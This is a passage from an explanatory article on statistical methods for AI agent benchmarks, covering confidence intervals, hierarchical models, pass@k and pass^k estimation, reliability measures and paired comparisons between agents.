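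A popular variant adds a second stage, drawing *N* runs again from within each chosen task. In the same simulation, its intervals contained the true value 98.9% of the time and were 7.8 points wide. The extra stage counts run variance almost twice, since the observed shares already include it. The effect depends on how much of an agent's variance comes from runs. In Indeed's simulation, nearly all of it did, because the items were all about equally hard. For the invented agent, with five runs per task, the two-stage bootstrap would give a standard error of about 3.8 points instead of the correct 3.5.

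Some researchers recommend the two-stage version anyway. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the more conservative choice, and *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a version for agents that operate a computer through its screen. This version resamples scenarios within each application, then the settings of the environment, then the runs. The paper mainly criticizes resampling runs alone, which leaves out the variation between scenarios. That criticism is right when the interval is meant to describe the task population, but Indeed's results suggest that resampling whole tasks is enough to fix the problem. The case against the two-stage version is less clear with only a handful of tasks, because the one-stage bootstrap then tends to understate the variance, and some extra width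 may do no harm.

One of Indeed's other alternatives took the majority answer from each item's five runs before resampling, and its intervals never contained 70%. It measured the success rate of the majority answer, which is right more often than a single run's answer. With two possible answers and a 70% chance of being right on each run, for example, the majority of three runs is right 78% of the time.

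When tasks come in families, the evaluator draws whole families in step 1. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software with a visual interface, includes families of tasks based on the same game. Resampling whole families widened an interval for the gap between two agents only slightly, from 13.8–48.3 points to 11.5–50.0 points, but the evaluators could not have known this without trying it.

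### An interval for a fixed benchmark

What a bootstrap interval measures depends on what is resampled. *BC-Bench* (Sun and Hansen, 2026) tested coding agents on 101 repairs to Microsoft's business software, written in a specialised language called AL. Each agent attempted the full set of repairs five times. Sun and Hansen calculated a success rate for each run and bootstrapped the five rates. Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.5%, with a 95% interval of 65.7% to 71.3%.

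Every resample contains the same 101 tasks, so the interval reflects only how the score changes from one full run to the next, a limit Sun and Hansen state. Predicting how the agent would do on other AL repairs requires a wider interval, which can be roughly calculated from the published results. The agent solved 49.5% of the tasks in all five runs. To average 68.5% overall, it must have passed a little under 40% of its runs on the remaining tasks. However those passes were spread across the tasks, the standard error for the task population must be between about 3.1 and 4.2 points. At its narrowest, the interval would therefore run from 62% to 75%, more than twice the published width.

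Five numbers are also very few to bootstrap. For the mean of five roughly normal values, the standard interval based on Student's t distribution extends 2.8 standard errors to each side, while a bootstrap interval typically extends about 1.8, so the published interval is probably somewhat too narrow even for the fixed benchmark. The formula for SE_fixed avoids this problem because it uses all 505 outcomes instead of five averages.

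*HandsOn* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot hands, reports both kinds of interval. One bootstrap keeps the list of tasks fixed and redraws each task's ten outcomes from its observed success rate. A second redraws the tasks as well. The first treats success as impossible on any task with no successes in ten trials, because every resample gives that task ten failures. This matters for *HandsOn*, where only 29 of 660 trials succeeded, and the paper warns that 0 out of 10 does not mean a success probability of zero.

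### Small benchmarks

Most of the intervals above extend 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score. This method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent values is approximately normally distributed. The approximation is inaccurate when there are few tasks or the score is near 0% or 100%. For example, an agent that completes 18 of 20 tasks gets an interval of 77% to 103%, and one that completes all 20 gets an interval of zero width.

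Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates evenly from 0 to 1 and simulated 200 evaluations of each at four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. The ordinary bootstrap also did badly, because if an agent passes all 20 questions, every resample also has 20 passes.

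The normal formula fails mostly when the true success rate is close to 0% or 100%. An agent with a true success rate of 98% will complete all of 100 independent tasks about 13% of the time, and the formula will then give an interval that excludes 98%. When the true rate is near 50%, the formula is almost exactly right with 100 tasks.

Three better methods exist for *n* independent tasks with one run each.

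The *Wilson interval* changes which rate supplies the standard error. The normal formula calculates it at the observed score *s*, which is why it collapses at 100%. Wilson's method instead asks, for each possible true rate θ, whether *s* lies within 1.96 of the standard errors that θ would produce, and keeps every θ that passes. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives, with z = 1.96,

$$\frac{s + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

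For an agent that succeeds on 18 of 20 tasks, the interval is 70% to 97%. Its centre is 84%, below the observed 90%, because a high score on a few tasks is more likely to be far above the true rate than far below it.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the success rate at which 18 or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 18 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. The method guarantees coverage of at least 95%, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary.

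The *Beta posterior* is a Bayesian method. It starts from a prior, a distribution describing the evaluator's beliefs before seeing any results, and updates it with the data. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after S successes in n tasks the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S). The middle 95% of that distribution is a *credible interval*. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval. Many people wrongly interpret a confidence interval this way.

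| Method | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 58 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 77% to 103% | 100% to 100% | 48% to 68% |
| Wilson | 70% to 97% | 84% to 100% | 48% to 67% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 68% to 99% | 83% to 100% | 48% to 68% |
| Beta posterior, even prior | 70% to 97% | 84% to 100% | 48% to 67% |

With only ten trials, even a good method gives a wide interval. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which tests automatic ways of programming robots, lists the Wilson interval for every possible result of ten trials. The interval is 0% to 28% for no successes and 24% to 76% for five.

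None of the three methods accounts for repeated runs, so entering 290 passes in 500 runs would repeat the mistake of counting runs as tasks. Survey statisticians handle this with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would give the same standard error. For the invented agent with five runs per task, this number is s(1 − s)/SE² = 0.2436/0.0012, or about 200. Wilson's formula with n = 200 then gives an interval of 51% to 65%.

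### Miller's formula or Bowyer's alternatives?

Miller recommends the normal formula because it applies to any score with finite variance, including partial credit, and extends to clusters with one added term. He considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the measure is complicated. Results from Indeed support this for large samples. With 200 items and five runs each, the normal formula had 94.7% coverage and the bootstrap 95.2%, with nearly the same width. But Indeed still prefers the bootstrap because the same code also works for skewed quantities such as cost and for measures that aren't averages.

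Bowyer and colleagues don't dispute that the formula works when its conditions hold, but they argue that agent benchmarks increasingly fail to meet them because difficult, realistic tasks are expensive to write. MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, has only 75 tasks. FrontierMath has about 300 problems, but they are split into 23 categories, so the score for one category can depend on just one or two problems. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size at which the normal formula becomes safe, and point out that the alternatives are just as easy to run and no worse on large benchmarks.

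For a single success rate with one run per task, Bowyer and colleagues are right. Wilson's interval takes one line of code, and there is no reason to use anything less reliable. The disagreement matters more for clustered tasks. In their simulations with few tasks, neither the ordinary nor the clustered normal formula had the right coverage, and only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster did. But that test favoured the Bayesian model, because the simulated data came from the same distributions that the model assumed. When the two match, credible intervals have the right average coverage by construction. Bowyer and colleagues also tried data that did not match the prior, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal formula.

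The interval's reliability depends on the number of independent units, whether tasks or task families. If an agent scores 60% on 500 unrelated tasks, the evaluator can safely use Miller's interval. If the 500 tasks came from ten projects, the evaluator would have only ten observations to estimate the variation between projects, and the clustered formula would be unreliable however many runs the agent made.

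### When the agent never succeeds

A score of zero often matters most when the task is dangerous, such as breaking into a computer system. Suppose an agent tries 50 independent tasks once each and fails them all. The normal formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%. An upper bound is more useful. It is the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with 50 failures.

If the success rate is θ, the chance of failing all 50 tasks is (1 − θ)⁵⁰. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the θ at which this chance falls to 5%:

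$$(1-\theta)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

So the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 6%. The approximation 3/n, where n is the number of tasks, also gives 6% here. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 tasks without a success.

Repeated runs don't tighten the bound in the same way. Suppose the 50 failures came from ten runs at each of five tasks. An agent that always succeeds at 40% of the tasks in the wider class and always fails at the rest would have an 8% chance of being given five tasks it can't do, and then all 50 runs would fail. To allow for agents like this, the evaluator has to count five observations instead of 50, which raises the upper bound to 45%. The ten runs at each task do indicate that the agent's success probability on that particular task is probably below 26%.

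### Models with a difficulty for every task

The methods so far reduce each task to its observed share of passes. A *hierarchical model* gives each task its own success probability, assumes that these probabilities come from a common distribution, and estimates the distribution and the individual probabilities together.

The result is *partial pooling*, which moves each task's estimate towards the average, and further when the task has few runs. A simple version gives the observed share a weight of τ²/(τ² + v/N) and the average the remaining weight. For the invented agent with five runs per task, the observed share's weight is 0.0896/0.1204 = 0.74. A task with five passes out of five gets an estimate of 0.74 × 100% + 0.26 × 58%, or about 89%, and a task with no passes gets about 15%. The true probabilities are 90% for an easy task and 10% for a hard one, so these estimates are closer than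 the observed shares of 100% and 0%.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software for Bayesian models of this kind. The team works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where running a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars. They object that Miller's methods need roughly 20 to 30 results in every group, and that averaging results before the analysis discards information about where the variation arises. Their models can handle several levels at once, such as runs within tasks within subject areas.

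In one example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The simple average over all questions is about 78%, while the hierarchical model estimates overall performance near 65%, halfway between the two areas. They present the simple average as an overestimate, but most of the difference comes from giving the two areas equal weight, which doesn't require a hierarchical model. Whether equal weight is right depends on what the score should represent.

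Keller and colleagues at NIST tested related hierarchical models, without the Bayesian priors, on results from 22 language models and three question-answering benchmarks. For the wider class of questions, the hierarchical models gave much the same success rates as simple averages but narrower intervals. The gain in precision depends on extra assumptions about how difficulty varies, though the evaluator can check some of them against the data. The hierarchical models also separate task variance from run variance. Two groups of questions in BIG-Bench Hard, one about tables and one about logical fallacies, had the same average score of roughly 83%. On the table questions, the language models were more consistent from run to run than on the fallacy questions, but their performance varied more between questions.

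Hierarchical models look most attractive when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compared them with simple intervals and two kinds of bootstrap on an agent benchmark. As the amount of data changed, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times as stable as those from the cluster bootstrap. Stable estimates may still be inaccurate, because a prior steadies an estimate whether or not the prior is right. With very few tasks, an evaluator should therefore report how the interval changes under a different prior.

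### More variation than coin tosses allow

Many of these models assume that the number of passes in repeated runs follows a binomial distribution. Real results often vary more than that, which statisticians call *overdispersion*. Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, studied it with a model in which an agent's ability and a task's difficulty together predict the success probability. They then let the actual probability scatter around the prediction according to a Beta distribution. The number of passes in *N* runs then follows a *Beta-Binomial* distribution, with variance

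$$N\mu(1-\mu)\left[1 + \frac{N-1}{\kappa+1}\right]$$

where μ is the predicted success probability and κ controls the scatter. A large κ brings back the binomial, and a small one means a lot of extra variation. Take five runs at a task with μ = 0.5. Under the binomial, all five runs agree only 6% of the time. With κ = 1, they agree 49% of the time.

The Beta-Binomial version fitted much better on both of Buran and Čadek's benchmarks, the mathematics competition AIME 2025 and the agent benchmark Toolathlon. The ranking of agents hardly changed, but standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty. According to the summary of AISI's *HiBayES*, the Beta-Binomial also fitted better on the agent benchmark GAIA, where many tasks were either always or never solved. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can rediscover known security flaws, repeated attempts at the same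 flaw also had the same outcome more often than they would under a binomial model.

Overdispersion can have two causes, which affect the interval differently. The first is that an agent may be unusually good or bad at a particular task, for instance because it was trained on the software involved, so its general ability is a poor predictor of its chance of success on that task. The statistical model must then include the extra scatter, but the simple standard error calculated from one number per task is still correct, because it doesn't depend on that prediction.

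The other possibility is that the runs are not independent. Five runs made on the same afternoon share the same server load and the same state of any live websites, so they may agree with one another but differ from runs made the following week. In that case even the standard error for the fixed benchmark is too small. This may have happened when Sediqin and colleagues repeated their Claude Sonnet 4.6 experiment and far more tasks changed category than expected from the first round. An evaluator can't separate the two causes using pass counts from a single session, but can do so by spreading the runs over several days and checking whether results from the same day agree more closely than results from different days.

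## What do pass@k and pass^k add to an average success rate?

Two agents with almost the same success rate can differ greatly in how consistently they succeed on the same task. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, introduced Thinkingbox, the benchmark of business tasks mentioned in the previous section, and ran 18 models 20 times on each of its 507 tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of its runs and Kimi-K3 in 57.4%. Astra passed all 20 runs on 231 tasks and failed all 20 on 147, while Kimi-K3 passed all 20 on 68 tasks and failed all 20 on 31. Kimi-K3 can therefore do nearly all the tasks some of the time, while Astra can do fewer of them but is more dependable on those it can do.

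Two measures capture this difference. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k independent runs at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. For a task with success probability p,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

If an agent has a 70% chance of fixing the login fault from the first section, at least one of three runs will succeed 97.3% of the time (pass@3), and all three will succeed 34.3% of the time (pass^3). When k = 1, both measures equal the ordinary success probability. A benchmark's pass@k or pass^k is the average over its tasks.

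Pass@k suits work that somebody can retry and check. A developer with reliable tests can start five runs and keep one that passes. Without a reliable check, a successful run among the five is of little use, because nobody knows which one it is. Failed runs often look successful. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models and found that in 81% the agent had changed something in the database and then finished normally. In 67%, the last tool result also showed no error.

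Pass^k suits repeated work where each result takes effect without review. When an agent processes refunds, for example, a later success doesn't undo an earlier refund to the wrong customer.

### Estimating both from a limited number of runs

Evaluators estimate the two measures from c successes in N runs:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}} \qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

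Here $\binom{N}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k runs from N, which is zero when k is larger than N. Milletarì and Kundu credit the pass@k formula to Chen and colleagues (2021) and the pass^k formula to Yao and colleagues (2024).

Suppose the agent passes the login task in 7 of 10 runs, and k is 3. Ten runs form 120 groups of three. The three failed runs make up one group, so 119 of the 120 contain a success, and the estimate of pass@3 is 99.2%. The seven successful runs form 35 groups of three, so the estimate of pass^3 is 35/120, or 29.2%.

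These estimates are unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the evaluation they average out to the true value. Any three runs picked in advance are independent attempts, so the chance that all three succeed is p³. The average over all 120 groups of three therefore also has an expected value of p³. The overlap between groups affects the estimate's precision but not its expected value.

Raising the observed rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. Here it gives 0.7³ = 34.3% instead of 29.2%. Suppose a task with a 50% chance of success is run twice, so the true pass^2 is 25%. The observed rate is 0%, 50% or 100%, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and the squares of those rates average 37.5%. This is too high because squaring an observed 50% gives credit for two successes when only one run passed. The unbiased formula gives credit only when both runs pass, which happens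 25% of the time. The equivalent estimate for pass@2, one minus the square of the observed failure rate, is too low on average, at 62.5% instead of 75%.

Li and colleagues deliberately use the shortcut for pass^20 because the unbiased estimate is zero for every task with fewer than k successes, so it hardly separates models on difficult tasks. But the shortcut overstates the result considerably when k equals the number of runs. The unbiased pass^20 from 20 runs is the share of tasks that the agent passed every time. For GPT-5.4 that is 128 of 507, or 25.2%, but its published figure is 30.6%. Grok-4.3 has a published pass^20 of 0.7% although it passed no task in all 20 runs. Claude Opus 5's figure of 47.5% matches its 241 tasks out of 507, so it seems to come from the unbiased formula and isn't comparable with the rest. A smaller k would have been better, since with k = 5 the unbiased formula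 gives partial credit to any task with at least five successes.

### Why the averaging comes last

Both measures have to be calculated for each task and then averaged. The invented 100-task benchmark shows how much the order matters:

| Tasks | Number | Success probability | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 0.9 | over 99.9% | 59.0% |
| Medium | 40 | 0.5 | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| Hard | 20 | 0.1 | 41.0% | under 0.1% |
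| Average over tasks | 100 | 0.58 | 86.9% | 24.9% |
| Formula applied to the average of 0.58 | | | 98.7% | 6.6% |

Putting the average success rate into the formulas makes the agent look almost certain to succeed eventually and almost incapable of succeeding five times in a row. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) explains the error in pass@k by Jensen's inequality. The curve of pass@k against a task's success probability p bends downwards, so its value at the average p is higher than the average of its values across tasks. The curve of pass^k bends upwards, so using the average p gives too low a result. Using the average p gives the same result as averaging across tasks only if every task has the same success probability.

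The figures in the last row give the chance that the agent completes every one of several different tasks drawn at random from a large class with this mix of difficulty. For five tasks, that chance is 0.58⁵, or 6.6%. Pass^5 is instead the chance that it completes one randomly drawn task in all five attempts. Pass^k therefore suits a company that sends an agent the same kind of request every day, while raising the average to the power k suits one that needs k unrelated jobs all done correctly.

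### How precise are the estimates?

Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the unbiased estimates. For pass^k on a single task it is

$$\sum_{r=1}^{k} h_r\,(p^{2k-r}-p^{2k}), \qquad h_r = \binom{N-k}{k-r}\binom{k}{r}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

Here $h_r$ is the probability that two randomly chosen groups of $k$ runs have exactly $r$ runs in common. Two such groups contain $2k - r$ different runs, so the chance that every run in both groups succeeds is $p^{2k-r}$. Subtracting $p^{2k}$, the chance for groups with no runs in common, gives the covariance due to the overlap. Replacing $p$ with $1 - p$ gives the variance for pass@k.

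For the login task with p = 0.7, ten runs and k = 3, the standard error is 22 percentage points for pass^3 and 5 points for pass@3. Ten runs therefore reveal little about how dependable the agent is on one particular task, but averaging over many tasks helps. With ten runs at each of the 100 invented tasks, the standard errors are:

| Measure | Fixed benchmark | Task population |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1.2 points | 3.2 points |
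| pass@5 | 1.5 points | 2.8 points |
| pass^5 | 2.1 points | 3.5 points |

An evaluator can calculate the task-population figure with the formula from the previous section by replacing each task's share of passes with its estimated pass@k or pass^k.

With only five runs per task, each task's pass^5 estimate is either 0 or 1, and the fixed-benchmark error rises from 2.1 to 3.3 points. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, calculates the worst-case error of pass@k and gives two to four times k samples as sufficient.

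The variance formula depends on the true p, and evaluators usually substitute the observed rate. This goes wrong when every run fails or every run succeeds, because the estimated error is then zero. If an agent fails a task ten times out of ten, its estimated pass@5 is 0%. But the one-sided 95% upper bound on p is 26%, which gives a pass@5 of 78%. Likewise, ten passes out of ten give an estimated pass^5 of 100%, although the true value could be as low as 22%. For a single task, it is safer to calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for p and put its endpoints into the formula for pass@k or pass^k. This works because both measures increase with p.

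### Two results from agents

In the 60,000-run study of coding agents, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated pass@k and pass^k from ten runs per task. DeepSWE-preview, with the R2E-Gym scaffold, had a success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral-2, with nano-agent, had a success rate of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of solving each task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 (five successes in a row) about 0.5%. The real figures are far closer together, so it must almost always solve some tasks and almost always fail many others. Still, its pass^5 is less than half its average success rate, while Devstral-2's is more than three quarters of its average.

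Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an optimistic bound on performance and pass^k a pessimistic one. These names are misleading if read as the range of scores that luck could produce. DeepSWE-preview's ten full runs all scored between 31.6% and 37.0%, because good and bad luck on 500 tasks mostly cancel out. The study's introduction also gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between best and worst cases, but that is the largest gain from one run to pass@5. For DeepSWE-preview, the gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is 37.4 points.

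Li and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completing business tasks that were not in the benchmark. Its success rate on Thinkingbox rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the original and trained versions at higher values of k. At both pass@5 and pass@20, the 95% interval for the difference included zero, but the trained version's pass^k was noticeably higher. They interpret this to mean that the model became more consistent at tasks it could already do, without learning to do many new ones.

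This interpretation is plausible, but the data don't rule out some gain in coverage. The original model already had a pass@20 of 89%, which left little room for improvement, and an interval that includes zero doesn't show that the difference is zero. The choice of training tasks may also explain the pattern. Li and colleagues left out tasks they judged the original model had less than an 8% chance of solving, so it got little practice on the kind of task it would have to start solving to increase coverage. The average also combines gains and losses, since the observed pass rate rose on 291 tasks and fell on 126, though many of these changes were small enough to be chance.

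### More attempts than anyone has run

The unbiased formulas work only for k up to N. Evaluators often want estimates for larger k, for instance to learn whether an agent that never succeeds in 16 runs might succeed in 1,000.

Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that success counts from N runs per task generally can't determine the average pass@k for any k above N, however many tasks the evaluator adds. Suppose one task has a success probability of 1 in 500 and another has 1 in 100,000. In 16 runs, both will almost always show no successes. In 1,000 runs, the agent has an 86% chance of solving the first at least once and a 1% chance of solving the second. Adding tasks would give a more precise estimate of how often the agent has no successes, but it wouldn't show how the success probabilities of those tasks are distributed. The same limit applies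 to pass^k, because N runs don't show how close to 1 the success probabilities are on tasks the agent solves every time.

Singh and Singh measured the ambiguity using public data with 10,000 language model answers to each of a set of mathematics and programming problems. They calculated which failure rates after 1,000 attempts would be compatible with the success counts from only 16 runs per problem. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the ratio of the highest compatible rate to the lowest ranged from 1.5 to more than 2,600.

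Forecasts of pass@k therefore need an assumption about how difficulty is distributed across problems. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume a Beta distribution, fit the Beta-Binomial model to the counts and allocate more of the runs to the hardest problems. Their forecasts came closer to the results of 10,000 real attempts than those of earlier methods. But when Singh and Singh tested a Beta-Binomial forecast on a set of school mathematics problems, the remaining failure rate it predicted was at least 85 times lower than a smoothed estimate from all 10,000 answers. A forecast can be useful, but evaluators should label it as one and report the measured pass@k separately.

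A rough range for pass@k requires no assumption about task difficulty. If a share q of tasks fails all N runs, the share that would fail all k runs lies between $q^{k/N}$ and q. For the invented agent, q is 13.1% with five runs, so pass@20 must lie between 86.9% and 99.97%, and its true value is 97.6%. With real data, the range must also allow for the uncertainty in q.

### When retries are not independent

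Both formulas assume that each run starts afresh and has the same chance of success. Thinkingbox gives every run its own copy of the database so that changes left by one run can't help or ruin the next. The simulated customer's wording also varies between runs, so Thinkingbox's pass^k covers some variation in customers as well as in the agent.

In practice, retries are often not independent. An agent that reads the error from its last attempt may do better than pass@k predicts, and Kazdan and colleagues exclude such methods from their forecasts for this reason. If retries share a cause of failure, such as a repeated misunderstanding or the same server fault, the chance of at least one success is lower than the formula gives, and the chance that all succeed is higher. An evaluator who cares about a particular retry procedure should test the whole procedure and count how often it ends in success.

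A cruder error is to apply the formula to things that aren't attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that set N to the number of test cases run on a single submission. Those tests all check the same code, so their results don't show what a second attempt would produce.

### Reliability beyond the frequency of success

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that even a complete account of how often an agent succeeds would leave out much of what engineers mean by reliability. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, the Princeton team divides reliability into four parts:

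- *Consistency*: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same.
- *Robustness*: whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently.
- *Predictability*: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates its successes from its failures.
- *Safety*: how often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the consequences are.

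They tested 15 models on GAIA and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with five runs per task. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats and asked the agents to rate their own confidence. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little, and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Pass^k would not reveal that weakness if every run used the original wording.

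One measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the observed share of runs that pass. For each task, the score is 1 if all runs have the same outcome and 0 if exactly half pass, so an agent that always fails scores 1. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent completes 16.7% of tasks and the most accurate completes 80.0%, but their outcome consistency is similar, at 0.80 and 0.85. Pass^k avoids this problem because it is high only when an agent succeeds consistently. The consistency score also depends on the number of runs. A task with an even chance of success scores 0.2 on average after five runs and approaches 0 only after many, so a fair comparison requires the same number of runs for each agent.

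Rabanser and colleagues point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, in response to the objection that reliability will take care of itself as agents improve. They accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. But when two agents have the same accuracy, one may fail on a known set of tasks that its owner can route to people, while the other may fail on any task. They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable, for example in a brainstorming tool.

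Their overall score is harder to defend than the separate measurements. It gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability, which is a judgment rather than an empirical result, and the results come from two benchmarks with one scaffold each. They leave safety out of the average so that good scores elsewhere can't hide rare but severe failures. Pass^k doesn't distinguish failures by severity, so a badly formatted reply counts the same as a deleted customer record.

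## When does one agent's higher score show that it is better?

Suppose agent A completes 72% of the tasks in a 500-task benchmark and agent B completes 69%, each in one full run. Whether A's 3-point lead could be luck depends partly on which tasks each agent completed, and the two scores don't show that.

If the agents had attempted different tasks, the evaluator could only combine their standard errors:

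$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

The variances add because chance variation in either agent's score can change the difference between them. Here the two standard errors are 2.0 and 2.1 points, so the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points. A 95% confidence interval for A's lead extends 5.7 points either way, from −2.7 to 8.7.

In fact both agents attempted the same 500 tasks. Both solved 320 of them and both failed 115, while A alone solved 40 and B alone solved 25. A *paired comparison* uses this information. The evaluator subtracts B's result from A's at each task, which gives a difference *dᵢ* of 1, 0 or −1, and calculates the standard error of the average difference *d̄* over the *M* tasks:

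$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

The result is 1.6 points, which gives an interval from about −0.1 to 6.1 points. This interval is little more than half as wide as the unpaired one, but it still barely includes zero.

Pairing helps because the same tasks tend to be hard for both agents. If a benchmark happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall and the gap between them changes less. Miller shows that pairing reduces the variance of the estimated gap by twice the covariance between the two agents' success probabilities, divided by the number of tasks. Only shared difficulty contributes to this reduction, because the chance variation in A's runs is independent of that in B's. When tasks come in families, the evaluator can apply the clustered formula to the per-task differences as it would to a single agent's scores.

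*McNemar's test* leads to nearly the same conclusion. If neither agent were better, each of the 65 tasks that only one agent solved would be equally likely to go to A or B. A split at least as lopsided as 40 to 25 would then occur about 8% of the time. This figure is the *p-value*, and by convention a difference is usually called statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%. If just one of B's 25 tasks had gone to A instead, the split would have been 41 to 24 and the difference just significant.

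### Why repeated runs help more in a comparison

Repeated runs can't reduce the standard error of one agent's score below the limit set by task variance, which is 3.0 points for the invented 100-task benchmark. The standard error of a paired comparison can fall below that limit because the difficulty that two agents share cancels out. Suppose a change to the scaffold leaves the agent's chance of success at every task unchanged. With one run per task for each version, the paired standard error of the difference in scores is 5.5 points, all from run variance. With 20 runs per task, it falls to 1.2 points, while the unpaired standard error would still be 4.4.

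Real agents never match this closely, so the benefit depends on how similar they are. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured this by *all-pairs comparison*. Wang calculated the variance of the difference between every possible pair of models on each benchmark, covering more than 100,000 pairs. Where a model had answered each question several times, Wang also split this variance into run variance and task variance. Task variance is the variation from task to task in the gap between the two models' success probabilities.

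With one run per task, the paired standard error of the difference between two models' scores is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score, $\sqrt{s(1-s)/M}$, where $s$ is the score and $M$ is the number of tasks. Readers can therefore check a published lead without task-level results. Two agents scoring around 70% on 500 tasks need a gap of about 4 points for the difference to be statistically significant, and two scoring around 58% on 100 tasks need almost 10. Agents A and B need only a little over 3 because they agree on more tasks than most pairs do.

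Wang also found that run variance usually exceeds task variance in paired comparisons, so averaging over several runs removes most of the error. HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, shows how much this can matter. The figures are for typical pairs of models that solve about half the problems:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
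| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The gain from pairing can be even larger when the two models are closely related. Wang compared two training methods on SWE-bench Verified, starting from the same model. An unpaired analysis did not detect a difference. In a paired analysis, the difference was 1.7 standard errors with one run per task, and 3.5 standard errors when each task's results were averaged over five successive stages of training.

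These results come mostly from language models answering questions. The public SWE-bench leaderboard has only one run per agent, so nobody can use it to separate run variance from task variance. Two agents built very differently may also succeed on different kinds of task, which would make the task variance larger.

Averaging also assumes that the relevant measure is the success rate, rather than pass@k or pass^k. With enough runs, even a useless gain of a tenth of a point becomes statistically significant. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) addresses this by setting in advance a margin below which differences are ignored. With a margin of 2 accuracy points, models that had been clearly separated were no longer distinguishable.

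### How many full runs does a comparison need?

The number of full runs needed to detect a gain depends on the evaluator's choice of the smallest gain worth detecting (Δ), the significance level (usually 5%) and the *power*, which is the chance of detecting a gain of size Δ if it is real.

Let σ be the standard deviation of an agent's score from one full run to the next. If each agent makes *n* full runs, the difference between their averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A 5% test counts a gap as significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall short half the time. For the observed gap to be large enough 80% of the time, the true gap must be a further 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting Δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

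$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Bjarnason and colleagues applied this formula to the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in their 60,000-run study:

| Gain to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs per agent | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
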